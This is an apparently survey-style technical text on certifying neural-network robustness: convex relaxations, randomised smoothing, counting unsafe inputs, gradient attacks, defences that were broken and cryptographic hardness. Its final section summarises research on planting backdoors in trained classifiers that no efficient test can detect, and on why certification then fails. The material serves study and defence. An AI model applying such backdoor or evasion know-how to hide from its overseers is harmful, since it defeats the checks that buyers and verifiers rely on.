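A relaxation can include this fact by requiring that the three distances between any three points in the cube add up to at most 2. This gives the exact answer for T, but only narrows the gap for larger graphs. The next table shows this for graphs in which every pair of points is linked, with each coordinate between 0 and 1.

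| Points in the graph | Intervals | Triangle relaxation | Joint relaxation of every three points | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 6.67 | 6 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 4,950 | 3,300 | 2,500 |

With five points, the joint relaxation allows all ten distances to be 2/3, for a total of 20/3, because any three points then satisfy the condition. No actual arrangement of the five points has a total above 6. Larger groups give tighter bounds but take more computation, since both the number of groups and the work for each grow quickly. Treating the whole network as one group would give an exact answer, but *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* points out that computing this relaxation is no easier than the original verification problem.

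### Choosing a network that is easy to certify

Everything above takes the network as given. A developer who is still designing or training a network can aim for one that is easier to certify, because the difficulty can vary greatly even among networks that compute the same function. Baader and colleagues describe two ReLU networks for the function that is 1 for inputs below 0, falls linearly to 0 as the input rises to 1, and stays at 0 for larger inputs. For inputs between 0 and 1, interval analysis gives an upper bound of 1.5 for one network and the true maximum of 1 for the other.

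We can improve T in the same way by adding one unit:

2 − ReLU(2 − T(x)).

In the original cube, T is at most 2, so the new network computes the same function there. Intervals still bound T between 0 and 6, and therefore 2 − T between −4 and 2. The added ReLU unit cuts this second range to between 0 and 2, which puts the final output between 0 and 2 as well. That is below the threshold of 2.5, so intervals now certify the input. But we could choose a cap of 2 only because we already knew the maximum of T, and for a large graph, finding that maximum means finding the size of the maximum cut.

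Baader and colleagues prove that for every continuous function f on a closed and bounded set, and every δ above 0, some ReLU network has interval bounds within δ of the minimum and maximum of f on every box in the set. A box can be a single point, so the network also approximates f itself to within δ. The result strengthens the classical theorem that neural networks can approximate any continuous function. It also means that intervals are, in principle, precise enough to certify an accurate classifier, provided that a robust one exists.

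Their construction cuts the range of f into slices at most δ/2 high. For each slice, a subnetwork outputs 1 wherever f is clearly above the slice and 0 wherever it is clearly below. A cap like the one on T keeps the subnetwork's interval bounds between 0 and 1, so an uncertain slice adds at most δ/2 of error. On any box, at most four slices are uncertain, two near the minimum of f and two near its maximum, so the bounds are off by at most δ at either end.

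The error δ can't be reduced to zero in general. For instance, no ReLU network that computes |x| has an interval upper bound of exactly t on every interval from −t to t. For the bound to be exact, each term in the output would have to reach its own bound at both ends of the interval, since |x| equals t at both. The same would hold for every active unit in the previous layer, and so on back to the input. But x reaches its upper limit only at the right end and its lower limit only at the left, so every term would have to be constant near 0, which |x| is not. The triangle relaxation does give the exact upper bound for |x|, because its upper bounds for ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) add up to t.

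The construction is also far too large to build for images. Each subnetwork may need a separate piece for every box in a fine grid in which f is high. With just three grid values per pixel value, the grid for a 32 × 32 colour image has 3 to the power 3,072 boxes, which is more than 10 to the power 1,400.

Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, extend the existence theorem to sigmoid, tanh and most other common units, and show that no construction can be efficient in general. They study the problem of estimating a network's output range to within an error δ, when its inputs and outputs are between 0 and 1. If δ is 1/2 or more, the problem is trivial, because an estimate of 1/2 is never off by more than 1/2. For every smaller δ, they prove that the problem is strictly harder than the NP-complete problems, assuming that coNP is not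 contained in NP. The dividing line is 1/2 because a network's maximum output could be 1 if a formula can be true and 0 if it can't, and any estimate of that maximum with an error below 1/2 would show whether the formula can be true.

If we could quickly convert any network into an equivalent one with tight interval bounds, a single pass of interval arithmetic would give us the original network's range. Computing that range is hard, so the conversion must be hard too. The same argument applies to any other relaxation that is fast to compute. Wang and colleagues conclude that constructing a provably robust network is hard even for someone who already has a robust one.

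This theorem is about converting arbitrary networks, so it doesn't rule out training an accurate and certifiable network for a particular task. The relaxation that gives the tightest bounds on a finished network is not necessarily the best one to train with. Melis and colleagues note that training with tighter linear relaxations has consistently given worse results than training with intervals. Earlier work attributes this partly to a harder optimization problem.

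## Can random sampling replace a proof?

Running a classifier on random points of a perturbation set takes little compute for a network of any size, but it can't rule out an adversarial example. Randomised smoothing changes the classifier so that it takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input. The vote shares can't change quickly as the input moves, which gives certificates for networks far too large for exact verifiers. However, each certificate holds only with a stated probability, applies to the vote rather than the original network, and is much weaker against an attacker who can change every pixel slightly.

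### What plain testing establishes

Suppose a classifier changes its label on a fraction q of a perturbation set. The probability that n independent random points all miss this region is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is below about 5% if q is above 3/n. So if n tests find no failure, we can say with 95% confidence that q is below about 3/n.

A million such tests put q below about three in a million. But a 32 × 32 colour image can have about 10 to the power 3,780 altered versions, so as many as 10 to the power 3,774 of them could still be adversarial.

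An attacker also doesn't choose points at random. Suppose a classifier changes its label when the average change over 3,072 pixel values exceeds ε/2, where ε is the largest change allowed to each value. Raising every pixel value by slightly more than ε/2 gives an adversarial example, and a gradient attack finds one immediately. At a random point, the increases and decreases nearly cancel, and the probability that their average exceeds ε/2 is below 10⁻¹⁶⁶, which is too small for any feasible number of random tests to find the failure.

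### A vote over noisy copies

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) turns any base classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. For an input x, g returns the label that f is most likely to give after independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every coordinate of x.

Let A be the winning label and pA the probability that f gives this label to a noisy copy of x. If an attacker moves x by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by δ too. The probability of A falls the most if f has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with A on the side the cloud is leaving. Even then, the new probability of A is

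Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 length of δ and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z. A still has a majority if this is above 1/2, which is true whenever ‖δ‖ is less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(pA).

For example, if σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(pA) is 2.33 and R is 1.16. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a perturbation of this size could change a thousand of them by about 9/255 each.

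The formula can be applied without knowing how f works. Earlier guarantees for the same method gave smaller radii. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) traces the first of them to differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect a published result. Cohen and colleagues also prove that, with two labels, no larger radius can be guaranteed from pA alone. For any δ longer than their radius, some base classifier has the same pA at x, but its smoothed version changes its label at x + δ.

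### From votes to a certificate

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Draw 100 noisy copies of x and take the most common label as the candidate A.
2. Draw 100,000 new copies and count how many of them f labels A.
3. Calculate a lower confidence bound on pA that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If the bound is above 1/2, put it into the formula for R. Otherwise, abstain.

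A lower bound of 0.99 on pA requires about 99,100 of the 100,000 votes to be for A. Even a unanimous vote doesn't prove that pA = 1. The reasoning behind the 3/n rule gives a lower bound of α^(1/n) for n unanimous votes, where α is the allowed failure probability. For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.99993, so the certified radius can't exceed about 3.8σ. Raising this limit to 5σ would take about 24 million unanimous votes. The limit applies even if f gives every input the same label and the true radius is therefore infinite.

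The failure probability is taken over the random noise used in certification. For each input, there is at most a 0.1% chance that the procedure returns a radius that is too large. Over 10,000 inputs, the expected number of such errors is at most ten, and an assurance argument has to account for them. Sampling is used only to bound pA, and if that bound is correct, the theorem guarantees that no attack within the radius can change the label of g.

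The certificate does not apply to f, which may have an adversarial example next to x. A developer who certifies g must therefore also deploy the vote. The deployed system can only estimate g from a limited number of copies, so it abstains when the vote is close. An attacker may be able to force it to abstain by moving x to where the vote is nearly tied, even within the certified radius.

In 2019, smoothing was the only certified defence that anyone had shown to be feasible on full-resolution ImageNet photographs. Cohen and colleagues reported these results:

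| Noise level σ | ℓ2 radius | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 57% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 57% | 19% |
| 1 | 3 | 44% | 12% |

More noise allows larger certified radii but hides more of the image. The base classifier must recognise noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on them. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on one graphics card.

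### Small changes to every coordinate

The certificate covers an ℓ2 ball, but many attacks use the ℓ∞ norm. Changing all d coordinates by ε produces an ℓ2 change of ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius of R certifies an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. For a 32 × 32 colour image, √d is about 55, so the ℓ2 radius of 1.16 certifies an ℓ∞ radius of 0.021, about two thirds of the usual attack radius of 8/255 (0.031). For a 224 × 224 photograph, the same R gives 0.003, which is less than 1/255.

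Three papers from 2020 show that a different kind of noise can't do much better. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine et al., 2020) considers noise that is independent and identically distributed across coordinates. Its proof uses a base classifier that depends only on the sum of the coordinates. The noise in this sum has a standard deviation of σ√d, while an attacker who raises every coordinate by ε shifts the sum by εd, so an ε of the order of σ/√d is enough to change the vote.

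For pA = 0.99 and a runner-up probability of 0.01, their bound limits the ℓ∞ radius to 7.1σ/√d, while Gaussian noise certifies 2.3σ/√d. In the example with 3,072 coordinates, no noise of this kind with the same σ could certify more than 0.064 from these two probabilities alone. Matching the shape of the noise to the attack can reduce the certified radius. Uniform noise over a cube certifies an ℓ∞ radius that shrinks in proportion to 1/d, and with σ = 0.5 the radius stays below 0.0006 in this example.

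In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) allow any noise distribution but require the guarantee to hold for every base classifier. The noise must then look nearly the same after any allowed shift, because otherwise some base classifier could detect the shift and change its votes. An ℓ∞ ball contains shifts of length ε√d in many perpendicular directions, so the noise must be wide in all of them. For a fixed ε and a fixed gap between the top two vote shares, the noise variance must grow in proportion to d for at least 99% of the pixel values. Pixel values have a limited range, so when d is large enough, the noise hides the image.

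The broadest of the three results comes from *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020). It covers every scheme that uses only label probabilities under random noise, even if the noise distribution depends on the input. When d is large, no such scheme can achieve nontrivial certified accuracy beyond an ℓ∞ radius of order 1/√d.

These limits matter less if the extra pixels carry no new information. Cohen and colleagues point out that higher-resolution images tolerate more noise. If we enlarge an image by replacing each pixel with a 4 × 4 block of copies, averaging each block reduces the noise by a factor of four, so the classifier can tolerate four times as much. Since √d is also four times larger, the certified ℓ∞ radius needn't shrink.

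For ℓ2 changes, *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a related 2021 theorem that limits the certified radius to 5/√d times the radius of a ball containing roughly a share pA of the noise. For Gaussian noise, the ball's radius is about σ√d, so the limit is about 5σ. This limit falls as d grows only if σ must fall too.

The difference between the norms still affects applied work. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), a preprint, assumes an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget but derives an ℓ2 certificate. It warns against treating the result as a full certificate against that attacker.

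### Using more information about the classifier

All these barriers assume that the certifier uses no information about the base classifier except its votes, or that the guarantee must hold for every base classifier. More information can rule out the worst cases and allow a larger radius. For example, the flat boundary in the proof of the radius formula makes the vote share of A fall as steeply as possible when x moves. If measurements show a gentler slope at x, the base classifier can't have that boundary.

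*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) lists a 2020 method that uses such gradient information and a 2022 method that uses known invariances of the classifier. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) derives a larger radius by assuming a limit on the base classifier's Lipschitz constant. It also reports that a notable gap remains between certified robustness and the robustness that attacks measure.

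This information is hard to obtain. Finding the exact Lipschitz constant near an input is intractable for general networks, and a loose upper bound may not help. Developers can build networks with a small constant, but the method then no longer applies to arbitrary classifiers.

### Cost and errors in recent work

The number of network runs is still a major obstacle. In the preprint *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) report that certification typically takes tens of thousands of runs per input. Their method replaces most of the sampling with calculations on the network's output probabilities. They report that it reduces the computation needed for certification nearly tenfold on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and doesn't require training on noisy images.

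*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, a November 2026 preprint by Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, saves more computation by weakening the guarantee. Its baseline uses 2,000 runs per image, 50 to choose the label and 1,950 to certify it. The preprint replaces the 1,950 runs with a single run and a threshold set using a sample of ordinary inputs. On ImageNet, at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, the single-run test approved 56% of images, compared with 70% for standard smoothing.

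The sampling test's guarantee holds only on average. At the reported setting, at most 5% of future inputs should both pass the test and have a label that an attacker has changed. The attacker may choose any perturbation within the radius, but the original inputs must come from the same distribution as the sample, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who can choose the original images. It also doesn't hold separately for each class or group of inputs.

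Small changes to the voting procedure can invalidate the certificate. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) examines systems that discard some noisy copies, such as those on which the classifier has low confidence. The radius formula requires the probability that a copy both survives and votes for A. If a system discards nine copies in ten and 90% of the rest vote for A, that probability is only 0.09.

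The simplest example from Khilji and colleagues has one coordinate and σ = 1. The system discards noisy values between −1 and 1. Values below −1 vote for one label, and values above 1 vote for the other. At the input −0.1, the leading label gets 57.6% of the surviving votes, so the formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the label changes at 0, which is 0.1 away. If the calculation uses all the noisy values, including the discarded ones, it gives exactly 0.1. Khilji and colleagues also found label changes inside wrongly calculated radii for a confidence filter that other researchers had released. The original formula remains valid if the set of values the system keeps is convex, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its members.

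Researchers are also extending smoothing to new kinds of input. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026), for example, covers inputs that combine continuous data, such as images, with discrete data, such as text.

### Counting unsafe inputs

Plain testing estimates how much of a region is unsafe, but can an algorithm calculate this exactly? In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) study the violation rate, the share of inputs in a region that break a given safety property. They restrict inputs to a finite grid, such as the numbers a computer can store, so that the unsafe ones can be counted.

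They prove that exact counting is #P-complete. The class #P contains problems of counting solutions that a computer can check quickly, such as counting the ways to make a 3SAT formula true. An exact count also shows whether any solution exists, so counting is at least as hard as deciding whether there is one, which is NP-complete. A 1991 theorem by Seinosuke Toda implies that a fast algorithm for exact counting would also make it possible to solve every problem in Σ2P quickly, including the backdoor problem.

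The proof requires exactly one unsafe input for each way of making a formula true. Marzari and colleagues use the 2017 reduction by Katz and colleagues, which meets this requirement once it includes Sälzer and Lange's corrected test for 0 and 1.

We can quickly decide whether a linear classifier has any unsafe inputs whose coordinates are all 0 or 1, but counting these unsafe inputs is #P-complete. This is because it is equivalent to counting the ways to fill a knapsack without exceeding a weight limit.

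The exact algorithm of Marzari and colleagues uses a complete verifier to check whether a box contains an unsafe input and whether it contains a safe one. If it contains both, the algorithm splits the box in two and repeats the check on each half. For networks with two inputs and 64 ReLU units, the algorithm took more than three hours. With five inputs, it didn't finish within 24 hours.

The approximate algorithm CountingProVe repeatedly splits the region and keeps one side at random, until the remaining box is small enough for an exact count. Each unsafe input has a 1/2 chance of being kept at each split, so after s splits, multiplying the count by 2ˢ gives the right total on average. The algorithm repeats this process, reduces each estimate slightly and keeps the lowest. With 350 repetitions and a reduction of about 1.4%, the result is a correct lower limit on the number of unsafe inputs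 with a probability of at least 99%. Counting safe inputs in the same way gives an upper limit on the number of unsafe ones.

For one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, CountingProVe took four hours to place the violation rate between 2.35% and 5.22%. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, plain sampling needs only about 13,000 random inputs to give an equally narrow interval with 99% confidence. A network of this size can process them in well under a second.

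Approximate counting also can't certify that a region is safe. At these settings, the 1.4% reduction keeps CountingProVe's upper limit at about 1.4% or more in practice, even if the network has no unsafe inputs. That limit can be useful when inputs vary by chance, as with sensor noise, but only a violation rate of exactly zero rules out an attack.

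## How hard is it to find an adversarial example that exists?

For most networks that people train, finding an adversarial example is easy, even though the problem is NP-hard in general. An attacker needs only a perturbation that changes the label, not the best possible one, and following the gradient for a few steps is usually enough. For several kinds of network with random weights, a single gradient step provably works. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, some tasks have adversarial examples that no efficient attacker can find, and there are backdoors that no efficient test can detect.

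### Following the gradient

A gradient attack needs a score that is positive when the label has changed, such as the highest score of any rival label minus the score of the original label. It then works as follows:

1. Start at the original input or at a random point in the perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient of the score with respect to the input. This costs only a few times as much as running the network once.
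3. Move the input a short way in the direction that raises the score. For an ℓ∞ perturbation set, every coordinate moves by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its slope.
4. If the new point lies outside the perturbation set, replace it with the nearest point inside.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the label changes or the steps run out, then try another random start.

The fast gradient sign method takes a single step of the full size ε. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller ones.

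The network T adds up the three pairwise distances between its inputs. Its threshold is 2.5, and the search is limited to a cube of radius 0.65 around (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). From the random start (0.6, 0.4, 0.5), T rises if x1 increases or x2 decreases, while small changes to x3 have no effect. One large step in that direction, clipped to the cube, reaches (1.15, −0.15, 0.5), where T is 2.6 and the label changes.

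Four inputs are enough to make this method fail. Take the function g from the maximum-cut proof, for a graph whose four points are linked in a square:

g(x) = |x1 − x2| + |x2 − x3| + |x3 − x4| + |x4 − x1|.

If every coordinate lies between 0 and 1, the maximum of g is 4, at (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1). From the start (0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.2), a gradient attack raises x1 to 1 and lowers x3 to 0. It then stops at g = 2, because moving x2 or x4 lengthens one distance and shortens another by the same amount. The attack reaches 4 only if x1 and x3 both start above x2 and x4, or both start below them. This happens for a third of random starts, and the rest end at 2.

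Suppose a network adds up g for twenty separate squares. Its maximum is 80, but a random start leads there only about once in 3.5 billion tries. If the label changes at 79.5, even a million starts will almost certainly miss every adversarial example. If it changes at 39.5, every start succeeds, because each square contributes at least 2.

This largely explains why attacks can succeed on an NP-hard problem. The hardness proofs set the threshold just below the largest value the network might reach, so only a nearly perfect search can find an input that crosses it. There is no obvious reason why training would put the threshold there, and trained networks usually behave more like the case with the low threshold.

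### Networks with random weights

Several theorems show that gradient attacks succeed on nearly all networks of a given shape when the weights are random. The simplest case is a linear score w·x, where the d weights are independent normal numbers with variance 1/d and the input x has length √d. The score is typically about 1 in size, and w has length about 1. Moving x a distance t directly against w lowers the score by about t, so a move of length 2 is enough to change the sign about 95% of the time. For a 32 × 32 colour image, x has length 55, and the move is less than 4% of that. In general, the smallest change that flips the sign of a random linear score is of the order of ‖x‖/√d.

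A network is not linear, but it only has to be nearly linear close to x. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, a preprint, break the argument into three facts, each of which holds with high probability:

- The output at x is at most a in size.
- The gradient at x has length at least C.
- The gradient changes by at most C/3 anywhere within distance 2a/C of x.

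If the output is positive, moving x by 2a/C against the output's gradient makes the output fall at a rate of at least C − C/3 = 2C/3 along the whole path. The output therefore falls by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so its sign changes.

Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first theorem of this kind in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, for attacks that take many small steps. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) showed in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* that one step is enough for two-layer networks. For smooth units, they estimate that the gradient has length about 1 and changes by only about 1/√d per unit of distance. The network is therefore nearly linear over distances much smaller than √d, and the attack needs a distance of only about 1. For ReLU units, they note that a single direction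 that doesn't depend on the input would also work.

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the result to more layers, and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the upper limit on width. Montanari and Wu prove near-linearity only along the gradient, the only direction the attack uses.

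| Theorem | Random network | Condition on width | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fully connected, ReLU, fixed depth | Each layer much narrower than the one before | Many small steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Two layers, smooth units or ReLU | Less than exponential in d; for ReLU, also somewhat more than d | One step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Fully connected, ReLU, fixed depth | Narrowest layer at least a certain power of the logarithm of the widest | One step |
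| Montanari and Wu | Fully connected, most common units | Must grow with d, with no upper limit | One step |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, smooth units, fixed depth | Must not grow much from layer to layer | One step |

In all five, the perturbation is small in ℓ2 distance, and the theorem holds for any fixed input of suitable size, with high probability over the weights. Unlike in the theorems about concentration of measure, the vulnerability comes from the network, not the data. Daniely and Schacham point out that it therefore appears even when a robust classifier for the same task exists.

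Bartlett and colleagues prove that a random ReLU network computes a nearly constant function if its number of layers grows as a suitable power of d, so a network this deep has hardly any adversarial examples.

Deployed networks are trained, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether training preserves the near-linearity of networks with random weights. Montanari and Wu cite a theorem about trained two-layer ReLU networks, but it applies only when there are at most about √d training examples. For CIFAR-10's small colour images, √d is about 55, and the dataset has 50,000 training examples. There is some experimental evidence that gradient descent still finds nearby adversarial examples after training. Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to tell odd digits from even ones. For most of 1,000 test images, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a distance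 of a few times ‖x‖/√d.

But near-linearity can't be the whole explanation. Bubeck and colleagues recall that networks trained on one-step attacks partly resist those attacks but still fall to attacks with many steps. A single gradient is a poor guide to where these networks' adversarial examples are.

### Attacks with guarantees for other classifiers

Other theorems make assumptions about the data or the type of classifier, but allow any weights. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) assumes that the n coordinates of an input are independent and that the attacker may change any of them by any amount. If a classifier has a constant error rate, such as 1%, the paper's polynomial-time attack can make it misclassify almost every input by changing only on the order of √n coordinates.

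For example, suppose the inputs are 10,000 random bits and a classifier errs when at least 5,100 of them are 1, which happens about 2.3% of the time. A typical input has 5,000 ones, so 100 changes are enough, and fewer than one input in 500 needs more than 250. This error region is easy to reach because we know its shape, but the theorem covers error regions of any shape. The attacker only needs to query the classifier, query the correct labels and draw new random inputs. The attack goes through the coordinates in order, uses random samples to estimate the probability of an error given the coordinates already set, and changes a coordinate when doing so raises that probability enough.

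The result uses concentration of measure to give an algorithm for finding adversarial examples, as well as a proof that they exist. Like the original result, it assumes independence, but neighbouring pixels are far from independent. Marro and Lombardi describe the attack as exact, but it succeeds on only almost all inputs and doesn't look for the nearest adversarial example.

*On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) makes no assumption about the data but requires the label to be the sign of a polynomial of degree one or two. Given an ℓ∞ radius δ, its algorithm either finds an adversarial example within γδ or certifies that none exists within δ. It avoids NP-hardness by searching within the larger radius γδ for a perturbation at least as effective as the best one within δ.

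For linear classifiers, γ is 1, so the answer is exact. For quadratic classifiers, γ grows as √(log n), where n is the number of coordinates. If γ were 3 and δ were 0.01, a user would learn either that the input is robust at 0.01 or that it has an adversarial example within 0.03. If the nearest adversarial example is 0.02 away, either answer would be correct. Awasthi and colleagues also use the method to build an attack on two-layer ReLU networks.

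### How close do heuristic attacks come?

For trained networks, the best evidence comes from comparing the adversarial examples that attacks find with the closest ones that exist. Marro and Lombardi did this for about 2,200 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used three network designs per dataset and trained each in three ways: normally, on adversarial examples, and on adversarial examples with extra measures that make verification easier. On each image, they ran six standard attacks and one that added random noise, and kept the closest adversarial example that any of them found. An exact solver then searched for the closest one that exists, measured in the ℓ∞ norm.

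| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average overestimate of the distance, thorough settings | 4.09% | 2.21% |
| Average overestimate, faster settings | 4.65% | 2.04% |
| Images where the error was below 1/255, thorough settings | 80% | 98% |

The error was also predictable, since a straight-line formula estimating the exact distance from the attack's distance explained over 99% of the variation on average. Three well-chosen attacks did nearly as well as all seven on most tests. With the faster settings, the attacks took about eight hours on one desktop computer, while the whole experiment, including the exact solver, took about 45,000 core-hours.

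On these networks, a good set of attacks gives nearly the true distance to the nearest adversarial example, but it cannot certify robustness. If the nearest example is at 0.0300 and the closest one the attacks find is at 0.0312, they find nothing within a radius of 0.0310, even though an example exists there. Correcting for the average error would fix many such cases, but nobody could tell which ones it had missed.

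There are also good reasons to doubt that the same accuracy holds for large networks. The exact solver could handle only networks with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, and the normally trained ones classified only 48% to 56% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Marro and Lombardi also left out the cases where the solver couldn't prove it had found the nearest example (on average 12% for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10), which may be the cases where attacks do worst too.

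Size alone can make the maximum hard to find. With one square, ten random starts miss it less than 2% of the time, but with twenty squares even a million starts almost always miss it. Nobody knows whether large trained networks contain anything like this, because the exact distances needed for comparison can't be computed. Also, none of the three training methods was designed to mislead an attacker, whereas many published defences do so, on purpose or by accident.

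### Defences that failed

Suppose a developer rounds T to the nearest tenth before comparing it with 2.5. The rounded score is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is 0 and a standard attack never moves from its starting input. The adversarial examples still exist, but the attack doesn't find them, so the defence looks perfect in a test. An attacker who knows about the rounding can follow the gradient of T itself and find one immediately. Researchers call an attack adaptive if it takes the defence into account.

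Marro and Lombardi list a series of image-classifier defences that failed in this way or a similar one:

- Defensive distillation (2016) trains a second network on the output probabilities of the first. Carlini and Wagner broke it in the same year.
- Several detectors looked for properties that adversarial examples were supposed to have. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner generated examples without those properties.
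- MagNet (2017) used a model of what genuine images look like. Carlini and Wagner searched for images that the classifier got wrong and that MagNet also accepted as genuine.
- He and colleagues (2017) showed that combining several weak defences doesn't make a strong one.
- Roth and colleagues proposed a detector in 2019, and Hosseini and colleagues fooled it in the same year.
- Tramèr and colleagues (2020) and Croce and colleagues (2022) each broke a whole collection of more recent defences.

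Computational complexity may not be the main reason for this record. Marro and Lombardi name some simpler advantages of attackers. An attacker can concentrate on one input and study the finished defence. The defender has to protect a large part of the input space and guess what attacks will look like, without giving up much accuracy.

A list of broken defences provides little evidence about those that survived, and attack papers also contain mistakes, such as the oversized perturbations described earlier. But ten-year-old techniques still worked against commercial systems in 2026, which suggests that attackers haven't needed to improve much.

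### Making the search hard on purpose

Marro and Lombardi propose a defence called Counter-Attack, which accepts that adversarial examples exist and relies on the attacker's problem being too hard to solve. Before answering, it runs an exact attack on the input and refuses to answer if there is an adversarial example within ε. If an attacker has moved x by at most ε to a point x′ with a different label, then x is an adversarial example for x′, so the check detects this and the system refuses.

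To fool this system, an attacker must move x farther than ε, to a point that has a different label and is itself robust at radius ε. Marro and Lombardi prove that this problem is Σ2P-complete, while the defender's check is only NP-complete. This is again a worst-case comparison, and they expect the attack to be easy in practice if the attacker may move x much farther than ε. The system also rejects genuine inputs near a boundary, and the exact check is feasible only for small networks.

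Cryptography offers a stronger kind of hardness that applies to typical instances and not only the worst ones. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) uses digital signatures to build a task with this kind of hardness. A signature is a short string attached to a message. Only the holder of a secret key can feasibly produce a valid one, but anyone with the matching public key can check it.

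The construction starts with any classifier that has adversarial examples when an attacker may change a limited number of coordinates. A new task pairs every input x with a signature for x, and a new classifier checks that signature. If the signature is invalid, the classifier rejects the input as tampered with. Otherwise, it outputs the original classifier's label for x.

Changing only the signature doesn't help an attacker, since x and its label stay the same. If the attacker changes x to x′, they need a valid signature for x′, which no efficient algorithm can forge. A valid signature for x′ does exist, though, and an attacker with unlimited time could find it by trying every possible string. Because signatures are short, replacing one changes only a few coordinates. The old classifier's adversarial examples therefore still exist for the new one, but efficient attackers can't find them.

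This version is flawed because the classifier needs a public key that it couldn't learn from examples. Garg and colleagues fix this by generating a new key pair for every input and attaching the public key to the input as well. To stop an attacker from swapping in their own key pair, they store the public key in an error-correcting code, a redundant encoding that still gives the original key after many changes. Replacing the key would take more changes than the attacker is allowed.

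The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. It also assumes that inverting these functions takes exponential time, which allows the signatures to be short enough. A second construction works even if the classifier must give every input one of two labels and can't reject any. In this construction, efficient attackers cause almost no errors, while attackers with unlimited computing power can raise the error rate to about 1/2, which is no better than guessing.

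Garg and colleagues also prove a converse. Suppose a classifier resists efficient attackers better than unlimited ones, on data that a computer can generate efficiently. Then a computer can also efficiently generate logical formulas that almost always have a solution, yet no efficient algorithm can solve more than a negligible share of them. This condition is stronger than P ≠ NP, which guarantees only that some formulas are hard to solve. The NP-hardness of attacks is therefore not enough to protect a classifier.

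Garg and colleagues left open whether anything similar is possible for an ordinary task such as image classification. Photographs don't come with signatures. A camera could sign them, but that would protect only against changes made after the picture was taken. If an attacker put a sticker on a road sign beforehand, the photograph would still have a valid signature.

### Backdoors that no efficient test detects

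The same kind of cryptography can work against the person who checks a network. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a buyer who pays somebody else to train a classifier. The supplier may plant a backdoor, a hidden way to change the classifier's answers. They prove two main results, both under standard cryptographic assumptions:

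- A supplier can add a backdoor to any model so that no efficient test detects it by querying the model. This requires a secure signature scheme.
- For certain methods that learn from randomly chosen features, a supplier can plant a backdoor that no efficient test detects even with full access to the architecture, the weights and the training data. The supplier can follow the prescribed training method on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers.

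The paper concludes that under these assumptions "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". The first result shows this for buyers who can only query a model. For buyers who can inspect the weights, the theorem covers only specific learning methods, so it doesn't establish this for every deep network. Wurm notes that it neither implies nor follows from the worst-case hardness of finding triggers.

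The second result limits efficient certification. If the backdoor gives the supplier an adversarial example near every input, a sound verifier can never certify the backdoored network at any input. If an efficient sound verifier regularly certified honest networks of the same kind, the buyer could use it as a backdoor detector, because any certificate would show that the network is honest. No efficient detector exists, so the verifier must almost always fail on honest networks too, however robust they are. A slow, exact verifier could still distinguish honest networks from backdoored ones.

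A buyer can repeat the training with their own random numbers, which defeats a supplier who could tamper only with the original ones. They can also use randomised smoothing, whose certificates hold even if the base classifier has a backdoor.

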